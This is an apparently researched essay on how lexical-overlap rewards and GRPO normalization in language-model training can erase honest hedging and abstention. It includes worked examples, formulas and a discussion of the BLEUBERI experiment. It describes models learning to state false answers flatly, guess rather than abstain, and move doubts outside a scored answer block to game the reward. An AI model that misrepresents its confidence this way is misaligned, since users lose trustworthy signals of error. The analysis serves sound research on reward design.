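# Do lexical-overlap rewards punish honest hedging, uncertainty and appropriate refusal?

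## What overlap rewards are, and what it would mean for them to punish honesty

A lexical-overlap reward is a training signal that rises with the number of words, or runs of words, that a language model's output shares with a reference. The reference is a text that a person or another model has already written for the same prompt. BLEU, the best-known overlap score, dates from 2002, when researchers at IBM wanted an inexpensive way to compare machine translation systems. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers later turned such scores into rewards for translation, captioning and summarization, and how some of the resulting models learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Developers of chat assistants mostly trained on human preferences instead. Overlap scores are still appealing because comparing two strings takes little compute and needs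 no second model.

References usually state things without hedging. A model that writes "probably" or "I don't know" is therefore using words that the reference lacks, and training on overlap may teach it to stop using them. We can calculate how these words affect the overlap score, but only experiments can show whether training on that score changes how often models use them.

### Hedges, abstentions and refusals

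Suppose someone asks a model when the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, and the reference answer is "The bridge collapsed in November 1940." The output "It probably collapsed in 1940" contains a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim. "I don't know when it collapsed" is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the answer or the question has none. If someone instead asks how to weaken the cables of a bridge that is carrying traffic, "I won't help with that" is a refusal, in which the model declines on the grounds that complying would be wrong or harmful.

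Abstention and refusal are easy to confuse because "I can't answer that" could be either, and some studies count both as refusals. Whether the model was right to abstain depends on what it knows, while whether it was right to refuse depends on what the request would lead to. A model that has learned more chemistry should therefore abstain less on chemistry questions, but it has no reason to refuse less.

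Hedging makes a model more honest only if the hedges fall on the claims it is likely to get wrong. If a model puts "I think" in front of every sentence, readers can't tell which sentences to doubt. A reward could therefore halve the number of hedges and still make the model more honest, if the hedges it removed were on claims the model was likely to get right.

### How the scores work

Exact match is the strictest overlap reward. A program lower-cases both texts, strips punctuation and articles, and returns 1 if the results are identical and 0 otherwise.

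Token F1 gives partial credit. If the output and the reference share some tokens (roughly, words), precision $P$ is the shared count divided by the output's length, recall $R$ is the shared count divided by the reference's length, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Against the reference "Tacoma Narrows Bridge", the output "Narrows Bridge" has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. Its exact-match score is 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) uses both F1 and exact match as rewards, and takes the best F1 when a question has several acceptable answers. It computes both scores only on the text inside a marked answer block, so a hedge outside the block does not lower the reward.

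ROUGE-L takes word order into account. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the LCS by the reference length $m$ gives recall, and dividing it by the output length $n$ gives precision. Leite and Soares (2023), in *Evaluate Summarization*, combine the two in a formula with a weight $\beta$, and setting $\beta$ to 1 yields the common F1 form:

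$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2 \cdot LCS}{m+n}$$

"The cat lay on the mat" shares five words in order with "The cat sat on the mat", so it scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 6), or about 0.83.

BLEU looks at n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4. For each length it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, clip the counts so that a system cannot win by repetition: against "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" earns 2/7 for single words, since the reference contains "the" only twice. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty $BP$, where $c$ is the output's length and $r$ the reference's:

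$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

An output half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score. Because the mean is geometric, a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero, which happens often with short texts. Implementations that score single outputs therefore add smoothing, a small correction that keeps the precisions above zero.

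BERTScore, often used as a baseline alongside these metrics, compares the two texts using contextual embeddings, the vectors a language model computes for words in context. It can therefore give credit for a synonym where an overlap score would give none.

Token F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU all have the output's length in a denominator, so a word with no match in the reference enlarges the denominator without adding to the numerator. Papineni and colleagues intended this, and wrote that precision "penalizes spurious words". In their sense, "probably" is spurious whenever the reference doesn't contain it. In BLEU, however, an extra word also reduces the brevity penalty if the output was too short.

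Papineni and colleagues also warned that BLEU needs to agree with human judgment only on average over a whole test corpus. A system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia" scores poorly on that phrase, but they relied on such errors cancelling out over many sentences when comparing systems. Reinforcement learning also averages over many outputs, so some of these errors should cancel there too. But if nearly all references lack hedges, hedging consistently lowers the score, and averaging doesn't remove that penalty.

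### How a score becomes a change in the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the reference directly, without a score and without using the model's own outputs. For each token in the reference, training raises its probability given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. A model trained on thousands of flat assertions may still well learn to assert flatly, so SFT on the same references is a useful comparison for any overlap reward.

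In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is usually a reward model. People choose between pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a function $r$ so that the probability of preferring output $a$ to output $b$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This reward doesn't use a reference text, and how it scores hedges depends on how much the raters liked them. A correctness reward is simpler. It is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not, whatever the wording.

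Much of the recent work trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model samples a group of outputs, and each output $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Most versions also penalize drifting far from the starting model.

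If one output in a group of five is right, exact match gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The right answer gets an advantage of +2, and each of the other four gets −0.5, whether it is a confident falsehood or an admission of ignorance.

If no answer in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes the same outcome for groups of sixteen. Exact match therefore directly discourages abstaining only on questions where a guess is sometimes correct, not on those the model never gets right.

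Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it discards the absolute size of a penalty and keeps its size relative to the spread within the group. Suppose four outputs score 0.50 and a fifth, identical except for one hedge, scores 0.48. The mean is 0.496 and the standard deviation 0.008, so the hedged output gets an advantage of −2, equal in size to the +2 for the only right answer in the earlier example. In practice, long outputs differ in many other ways, and those differences usually outweigh a drop of 0.02. The size of the drop alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model will still hedge after training.

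### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. That confidence may be a number in the model's output or a probability that researchers take from its next-token predictions, and one can change without the other. Training with a reward could remove the word "probably" from a model's prose without changing its internal probabilities.

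The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 50 of them and gets 35 (70%) right, a gap of 0.20. It is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 right, a gap of 0. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. ECE can be zero even when the confidence scores don't help a reader decide which answers to check. This model is right 65 times in 100, so it could reach an ECE of zero by claiming 65% confidence in every answer.

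A proper scoring rule gives a model its highest expected score when it states the probability it actually assigns to being right. One example is $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.79 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%. An improper rule can reward exaggeration. If the score is $p$ for a right answer and $1-p$ for a wrong one, the same model's expected score is 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%.

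Overlap scores are not rules of either sort, because they treat expressions of confidence only as words to match against the reference. A proper scoring rule rewards doubt about a false claim and penalizes doubt about a true one. Adding "probably" to an answer lowers token F1 whether the claim is true or false, as long as the answer shares at least one word with the reference and the reference does not contain "probably". Truth affects the score only through the words that the rest of the answer shares with the reference.

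### Overlap rewards in 2025 and 2026

Overlap rewards are still used, most commonly to train research agents, which are models that search the web or a document collection before answering. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call token F1 the more commonly used reward in such work and cite seven earlier papers that trained on it. They argue against F1 because it can give high scores to false answers that share many words with the reference. They also object that exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Using a language model as the judge gave them much better agents.

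Later papers still use F1, with adjustments. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and otherwise gives the F1 score, but only if it is at least 0.3. *GRASP* (2026) includes the answer's F1 score in a search agent's reward, and scores only the agent's last answer so that the agent can't earn reward by listing candidates.

For longer answers, overlap tends to be one of several reward terms. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended medical questions. Its reward is a weighted sum of four terms: a format check, ROUGE-L F1 over characters, a relevance score from a neural ranking model, and a language model's grade for the reasoning. If a hedge lowers the ROUGE-L score, the other three terms can offset or compound the loss. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU as the entire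 reward for general instruction following.

Commercial tools have offered the option too. OpenAI sold reinforcement fine-tuning as a service in which customers supply the grader, and its *Graders* lists BLEU, GLEU, METEOR, several ROUGE variants and fuzzy string matching among the choices. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* documents the same string-based graders. These documents show that customers could train this way, but not how many did. OpenAI is closing its version. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* names o4-mini as the only supported model, and its *Deprecations* set that model's shutdown for October 23, 2026, with no new fine-tuning jobs for any customer from January 6, 2027.

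### Three claims, and what would test them

"Overlap rewards punish honesty" bundles together claims that could easily come apart:

1. Hedges lose score. Of two outputs that make the same claim, the hedged one scores lower.
2. Abstentions lose score. "I don't know" scores lower than a guess, even a wrong one.
3. Refusals lose score. Declining a harmful request scores lower than complying with it.

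Adding a hedge lowers the score whenever the reference lacks the hedge and the answer has some overlap to lose, because the extra words increase the denominator. BLEU can be an exception, since lengthening a short answer reduces its brevity penalty. Whether abstaining scores worse than guessing depends more on the metric. Under exact match, a wrong guess and an abstention both get 0, so guessing has the advantage only because it might be right. Under token F1, a wrong guess can get partial credit, for example for a shared surname, so guessing can score higher even when the model has no chance of being right. A threshold like the 0.3 above removes part of that credit. OpenAI advised customers to make their tasks "guess-proof" because lucky guesses make the training signal noisy. Lucky guesses also give guessing a higher expected score than abstaining.

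The third claim is the weakest, because it requires reference answers that comply with harmful requests. If the training data contain no harmful requests, the reward never scores a refusal of one, and any change in refusals must come from something else the model learned. If the data do contain harmful requests and the reference answers are refusals, overlap favours refusing.

References can also reverse the other claims. The example dataset in OpenAI's guide includes a question about whether a fictional company encrypts data in transit. The company's policy does not settle the matter, and the reference label is "needs review". A string match on that label gives full marks to the abstaining answer and none to a confident "yes". So a model that stops hedging after overlap training may have done so because of the scoring formula, its confident references, or a reward that gave no credit for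 abstention. The last cause applies equally to a correctness reward that never counts shared words.

Telling these apart takes an experiment that changes only the reward. Jayadas and colleagues ran one with three rewards and three random seeds for each, nine training runs in all. They kept the model, data, prompt and optimizer settings the same, so they can attribute any difference larger than the variation between seeds to the reward. However, they measured accuracy, not hedging. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained the same two small models with GRPO on ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two learned scorers, and also with SFT on the references. GPT-4 then rated the outputs from 1 to 5, covering factuality, relevance, clarity, conciseness and completeness. The larger model scored 3.59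 before training, 3.37 after training on ROUGE-L, and 3.98 after training on the learned scorer that Li and colleagues had built. A model could lose points by becoming either overconfident or clumsy, and the rating would not distinguish the two.

A direct test would keep such a design but change what it measures. It would count hedges before and after training, separately for right and wrong answers, since losing hedges on right answers is no loss of honesty. It would also report ECE and a measure of what ECE misses. To test abstention, it would need both questions that have no answer and questions the model can answer, because a model that abstains less may simply know more. To test refusal, it would need harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Without measurements from before training, if a model trained on BLEU hedged less than one trained on a reward model, we couldn't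 tell whether the first had lost hedges or the second had gained them. An SFT run on the same references would help separate the effect of the BLEU formula from the effect of the reference texts. If hedging falls equally under SFT and BLEU training, the confident references are the likelier cause, and replacing BLEU with a better way of comparing answers to the same references would probably not restore the hedging.

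## What one hedge costs: a worked example

Suppose the reference is "the treaty was signed in 1848" and a model gives one of the five answers below. All the text is in lower case, and token F1 and exact match ignore "the".

| Output | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the treaty was signed in 1848 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| i think the treaty was signed in 1848 | 0.857 | 0.680 | 0.833 | 0 |
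| the treaty was signed in 1846 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0 |
| i am not certain but i think the treaty was signed in 1848 | 0.632 | 0.381 | 0.588 | 0 |
| i do not know when the treaty was signed | 0.533 | 0.298 | 0.462 | 0 |

Under ROUGE-L, "I think" plus the copy contains all six reference words in order but is eight words long, so it scores 2 × 6 / (6 + 8), or 0.857. The answer with the wrong year loses one match and adds no length, so it scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 6), or 0.833. The hedged correct answer scores 0.024 higher, but a third hedge word would lower its score to 12/15, or 0.8, which is below the wrong answer. The seven-word preface lowers it further, to 12/19, or 0.632. The abstention scores 8/15, or 0.533, only because it repeats "the treaty was signed" from the question, and "I do not know" alone would score 0.

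Under BLEU, two hedge words are already too many. The eight-word output contains eight single words, seven pairs, six triples and five runs of four, of which the reference contains six, five, four and three. The brevity penalty is 1 for both of these outputs, so the scores are

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 0.680 \quad\text{(hedged, true)}, \qquad \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} = 0.760 \quad\text{(flat, false)}.$$

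The false answer does this well partly because the year comes last, where a wrong word breaks only one run of each length. A wrong word or a hedge in the middle breaks more. "The treaty was signed in about 1848" has only one hedge word but scores 0.643, less than the version with "I think" in front. "The treaty was probably signed in 1848" shares no run of four words with the reference, so its unsmoothed BLEU is 0. A common smoothing method adds one to every match count and every total, which raises the score to 0.50, compared with 0.84 for the same sentence with "probably" at the front. ROUGE-L is 0.923 in all three cases. BLEU thus penalizes hedges most when they sit next to the words they qualify, and these hedges often identify most precisely what is in doubt.

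### One-word answers

With the reference "Canberra", the output "probably Canberra" has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.667. "I think it is Canberra" has a token F1 of 0.333. Exact match gives both of them 0, the same as "Sydney" or "I do not know". Token F1 also gives "Sydney" 0, so both hedged answers score higher than the false one. In the treaty example, the false answer got most of its score from words that restated the question, but a one-word answer like "Sydney" has no such words.

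Exact match also gives no credit when the extra words express no doubt. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset that uses both scores, compared one person's answers with other people's for the same questions. The exact-match score was 77.0% and the F1 score was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential phrases, such as when one person wrote "movement of the monsoon trough" and another wrote "monsoon trough". That pair has an F1 of 0.667, the same as "probably Canberra".

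If the program scores only a marked answer block, as Jayadas and colleagues' does, the model can write "I'm not sure, but my best guess is" before a block containing "Canberra" and still get full marks. Training can still discourage such hedges, however. Piao and Park (2026) note in *GeneralThinker* that GRPO usually applies one advantage to every token of an output, including the reasoning. If a model's hedged attempts are wrong more often than its confident ones, as we would hope, training will make the hedges less likely along with the wrong answers. Hedging inside the block lowers the score directly, so a model could also learn to express its doubts outside the block instead.

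### Long answers

Let an output of length $n$ share $L$ words in order with a reference of length $m$. Adding $h$ unmatched hedge words changes ROUGE-L F1 from $2L/(m+n)$ to $2L/(m+n+h)$, so the output loses the fraction

$$\frac{h}{m+n+h}$$

of its score. $L$ has dropped out. For an output that otherwise copies an $n$-word reference, the loss is $h/(2n+h)$: 2/14 for "I think" on the six-word sentence, but only 7/607, or about 1.2%, for a seven-word hedge on a 300-word answer. Real long answers don't copy their references. If the ROUGE-L score was 0.25 to begin with, that 1.2% is a drop of 0.003.

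The penalty depends on how densely the model hedges. One disclaimer at the top of a long answer barely lowers the score, whereas two hedge words in each of fifteen sentences add 30 words and lower it by 4.8%. So if overlap training does change how a model hedges, we might expect it to cut claim-by-claim hedging, which is more useful, before blanket disclaimers.

BLEU has no recall term, so putting the same seven words in front of a copied 300-word answer lowers the score by about 7/307, or 2.3%. But the brevity penalty can turn this loss into a gain. Suppose the reference has 300 words and the output only 240. Seven unmatched words at the front reduce each precision by about 2.8% but raise the brevity penalty from 0.779 to 0.807, so the score goes up by 0.7%. With the matches held fixed, BLEU is proportional to roughly $e^{-r/c}/c$ while the output length $c$ is below the reference length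 $r$, which rises until $c$ is close to $r$. A model whose answers are shorter than the reference can therefore raise its BLEU score by adding hedges, as long as they don't break up matching phrases, though any other filler would work just as well.

### How GRPO restores a small cost

A loss of 0.003 sounds negligible, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose the outputs in a group are identical except that a fraction $f$ of them contain a hedge costing $d$. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation for a group of zeros and ones as $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Here it is $d\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and the advantages are

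$$A_{\text{hedged}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A_{\text{flat}} = +\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}.$$

The reward lost by hedging, $d$, cancels out. If half the outputs hedge, they get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether hedging lowered the reward by 0.143 or 0.003. If one output in eight hedges, it gets −2.65. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

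Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that this division, not the choice of baseline, changes the objective. For right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* puts the difference at nearly a factor of three. For a hedge that lowers the reward by 0.0115 and appears in one output of eight, the factor is about 260.

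Other fractional rewards have the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models with a reward equal to the share of people, out of as many as 40, who had chosen an item. If only one output in a group named an item that anyone had chosen, it got the same advantage whether one person had chosen that item or all 40 had. The paper calls this amplification a worst case, not the typical outcome. One run diverged, but a run on another model with a control on output length trained normally.

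It is a worst case for hedges too. If ROUGE-L varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.03 for other reasons, a hedge that lowers the score by 0.003 lowers the advantage by only 0.1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise, and that skipping this step produced better models when rewards were dense and noisy. That noise should largely average out over thousands of groups, but the 0.1 reduction does not because it is always in the same direction.

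### Warranted and unwarranted doubt

In the treaty example, adding "I think" multiplies ROUGE-L by 6/7 and BLEU by 0.680, whether the year is right (1848) or wrong (1846).

Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to 1848 being right, and that otherwise the reference contains some other year. Stating 1848 flatly has an expected ROUGE-L of $p + 0.833(1-p)$, and hedging has 6/7 of that. The flat answer leads by 0.998 to 0.856 at $p = 0.99$ and by 0.917 to 0.786 at $p = 0.5$, and it still leads at $p = 0.01$. A reward that encouraged calibration would favor hedging below some level of confidence. Here the flat answer scores higher at every $p$, so a model maximizing the score would never hedge, whatever its estimate of $p$.

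In absolute terms, a hedge lowers the true answer's score slightly more (by 0.143) than the false answer's (by 0.119), because the true answer started with a higher score. A reward designed for honesty would also penalize hedging more when the answer is true. But here the hedge lowers both scores, and GRPO's division removes the difference when only the hedge varies within a group.

### When some references hedge

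All of this assumes a confident reference. Suppose instead that a share $q$ of the references for questions like this one begin with "I think", and the rest are flat. A hedged output gets 1 against a hedged reference and 6/7 against a flat one. A flat output gets the reverse. The expected scores are

$$E_{\text{hedged}} = q + \tfrac{6}{7}(1-q), \qquad E_{\text{flat}} = (1-q) + \tfrac{6}{7}q,$$

and the hedged output leads by $(2q-1)/7$. Above $q = 1/2$ the model does best by always hedging, and below $q = 1/2$ by never hedging. Mixing doesn't help. A model that hedges a fraction $x$ of the time gets a weighted average of the two scores, which is a straight line in $x$ and so peaks at one end.

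This is a known kind of improper scoring rule. If we treat $x$ as a forecast of whether the reference will hedge, the expected loss is proportional to the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. In *Properization*, a paper on repairing improper rules, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show that the best forecast under this score jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of the event passes one half.

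SFT instead maximizes the expected log-probability of the references. For the choice between hedging and not hedging, that is $q\log x + (1-q)\log(1-x)$, which peaks at $x = q$. If 30% of references hedge, a perfectly fitted SFT model hedges in 30% of its samples, while a model that perfectly maximizes ROUGE-L never hedges. This difference disappears if the developers always take the most likely next token, because the SFT model then drops the hedge too.

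A model that reproduces $q$ can still be miscalibrated, because the references hedge where their writers were unsure, and the model may be unsure about other things. The value of $q$ can also vary by type of question. If a model learns that references hedge on forecasts but not on capital cities, the threshold applies separately to each type of question it can distinguish. Overlap training could then produce hedges in sensible places, provided most references on those questions hedge.

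The figure of one half depends on the rest of the answer matching perfectly. Consider adding a single word that has probability $p$ of matching the reference. Expected ROUGE-L goes from $2L/(m+n)$ to $2(L+p)/(m+n+1)$, which is an improvement when

$$p > \frac{L}{m+n} = \frac{\text{current score}}{2}.$$

For a long answer scoring 0.25, adding a hedge word raises the expected score if the word matches the reference more than one time in eight. So a model could learn to hedge in every answer when only a fifth of its references do. If the outputs in a group differ only in the hedge, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the gain against a hedged reference equal in size to the loss against an unhedged one, which moves the threshold back to one half. In ordinary groups, other differences dominate the standard deviation, so the threshold should stay closer to half the answer's score.

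Varied wording, by contrast, favors the flat output. Suppose every reference to the treaty question hedges, but with one of three equally common two-word phrases that share no words. An output using one of these phrases scores 1 against a third of the references and 12/16 against the rest, averaging 0.833. The flat output scores 0.857 against all of them. So a confident answer can score best even when every reference is uncertain, because a hedge raises the average score only if enough of the references use the same wording.

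BLEU gives similar results with a single reference, with a threshold of 0.53 in the treaty example. Using several references per question makes more difference. As Chang and colleagues explain, BLEU then takes each n-gram's maximum count over all the references, so a hedge needs to occur in only one of them. If the references are "the treaty was signed in 1848" and "I think it was signed in 1848", all eight words of the output "I think the treaty was signed in 1848" match. Only the n-grams containing "think the" don't match, and the output scores 0.765. This is just above the false year's score of 0.760, whereas with only the flat reference the hedged output scored well below it. If one of the references were identical to the hedged output, the output would score 1.

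With five references that each hedge 10% of the time, the chance that at least one hedges is 41%. But an unhedged output still gets full marks as long as one reference is unhedged, so extra references reduce the penalty for hedging without making it score higher than not hedging.

### What a KL penalty preserves

These all-or-nothing results describe a model trained only to maximize reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that they hold generally. The policy that maximizes expected reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is flawless and the model has explored every alternative. They add that even in translation or summarization, where a user may want only the single best text, losing the full distribution means losing a way to measure the model's uncertainty.

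The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution $\pi$ has moved from that of the starting model, $\pi_0$. With a weight $\beta$ on the penalty, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof: the penalized objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, so it is highest when the two coincide. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

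For a hedge that costs $d$, the formula multiplies the odds of hedging by $e^{-d/\beta}$. If the starting model hedges half the time, it ends up hedging this often:

| Cost of the hedge | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.143 (two words on a copied six-word answer) | 19% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.0115 (seven words on a copied 300-word answer) | 47% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 0.0029 (the same, with a ROUGE-L of 0.25) | 49% | 43% | 5% |

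The penalty can therefore protect hedges almost completely or not at all. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) set its weight to 0.001 in the mathematics runs and used no penalty in their main runs on long answers.

A moderate penalty also preserves the pattern of a model's hedging. If a model starts out hedging 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, the treaty costs with $\beta = 0.1$ reduce those rates to 55% and 6%. The model hedges less, but each remaining hedge is a better sign of error. The information in those hedges comes entirely from the starting model, and a smaller $\beta$ would erase it.

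The table leaves out GRPO's division, which enlarges the reward difference but doesn't change $\beta$. In a group where half the outputs hedge and nothing else varies, a reward difference of 0.0115 becomes an advantage difference of 2, which no ordinary penalty weight can offset. The division also affects where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated the end point for a reward that included a bonus for diverse answers, and found that dividing moved it by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

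### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Some newer methods still use a reference answer but don't count shared words. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced one, *RLPR*. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The training program replaces that answer with the reference answer and runs the text through the model again to get the probability of each reference token. The reward is the mean of those probabilities minus the mean without the reasoning, or zero if that difference is negative.

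The program discards the model's own answer, so a hedge in that answer doesn't directly lower the reward. A hedge in the reasoning matters only if it changes the probability of the reference answer. For example, "I'm not certain" might make an unhedged reference less likely and a hedged one more likely.

GeneralThinker uses the log-likelihood instead, which is the sum of the logarithms of the same token probabilities. This choice determines whether the reward is a proper scoring rule. Suppose one reference in five starts with a hedge, and the model gives the hedge probability $x$. The expected probability of the opening that occurs is $0.2x + 0.8(1-x)$. That is 0.68 for the honest $x = 0.2$ and 0.80 for $x = 0$, so the model does best by giving the hedge no probability. The expected log-probability is −0.50 at $x = 0.2$ and −0.93 at $x = 0.01$, and it is highest at exactly 0.2. Gneiting and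 Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the logarithmic score is strictly proper in general. The linear score, which is the probability given to what happened, is not proper and encourages forecasters to put too much weight on the most likely outcome.

So log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, unlike RLPR's mean token probability. But it is proper for forecasts of the reference text, which are forecasts of the truth only as far as the references are true.

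Yu and colleagues avoided products of probabilities because a small change in one unlikely token can change the product greatly. Reference tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05, which might reflect only a synonym, multiplies the product by five, while the mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. When they trained on the product, or sequence likelihood, instead of the mean, accuracy on the TheoremQA benchmark fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. That comparison didn't include the logarithm of the likelihood, and taking the logarithm makes a great difference to tiny probabilities.

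Kwiatkowski and colleagues did include it. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, using several different rewards. The table gives their results for a Llama model on the MATH dataset, with the reinforcement learning results averaged over two seeds. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely token, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the reference answer more probability, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero.

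| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability of the whole reference answer | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 |
| Log-likelihood | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| SFT, without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

Greedy accuracy is nearly the same for all four rewards, so the choice of reward has little effect on which answer the model ranks as most likely, but it has a large effect on how much probability the other answers get. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a model trained on plain probability gains almost nothing by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0, whereas a model trained on log probability gains a huge amount. Their log-likelihood models avoid being "*confidently* wrong", but have lower sampled accuracy because sampling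 sometimes picks one of the other answers.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the result isn't yet evidence about honesty. Perplexity is close to what the log-likelihood models were trained to lower, and the study measured neither ECE nor the wording of answers. On long answers the difference almost disappeared. For the same Llama model on the Alpaca instruction dataset, perplexity was 2.59 after training on mean token probability and 2.56 after either SFT or training on log-likelihood. Training on either reward had shortened the reasoning to fewer than 15 tokens, which left little for reinforcement learning to shape.

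The way GRPO scales rewards can undo the benefit of a log-likelihood reward. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's best guess is right 60% of the time. Half of its reasoning attempts give that guess 99% confidence, and half give it 60%. The 99% attempts score 0.50 higher in log-likelihood when the guess is right and 3.69 lower when it is wrong. On average, the 60% attempts score 1.18 higher, as they should under a proper scoring rule. But after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the 99% attempts get +1 when the guess is right and −1 when it is wrong. That averages +0.2, so training favours the overconfident attempts.

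The underlying reason, which Brehmer and Gneiting give in their work on forecasts of a real number, is that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Dividing by the group's standard deviation applies such a weight, because the standard deviation depends on which answer the reference contains. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtracted a mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so their models kept the benefit of the logarithm. Piao and Park did divide by it, and their log-likelihood baseline scored 36.4% on general benchmarks, against 34.6% for a right-or-wrong reward, and tied with that reward on mathematics and science. But they measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the division made the model overconfident.

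## A model trained on BLEU: the BLEUBERI experiment

In 2025 Chang and colleagues trained three language models with BLEU as the only reward. All three then used fewer refusal phrases than copies fine-tuned on the same reference answers. The project, called BLEUBERI, mainly tested whether an overlap score that takes little compute could replace a reward model, and the refusal rates are in an appendix. But the researchers changed the reward while keeping the prompts the same, so their experiment comes closer than any other to a direct test.

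### The design

The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where the number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions. All three were base versions, trained to continue text, with little or no training as assistants. Llama was the weakest at handling chat prompts, so Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples.

Those examples came from the Tulu 3 mixture, an open collection of 939,000 prompts with answers. Most of the 50,000 were writing tasks. People wrote about 45% of the answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. Chang and colleagues had the base model attempt every prompt, scored its attempts with BLEU, and kept the 5,000 lowest-scoring prompts for training.

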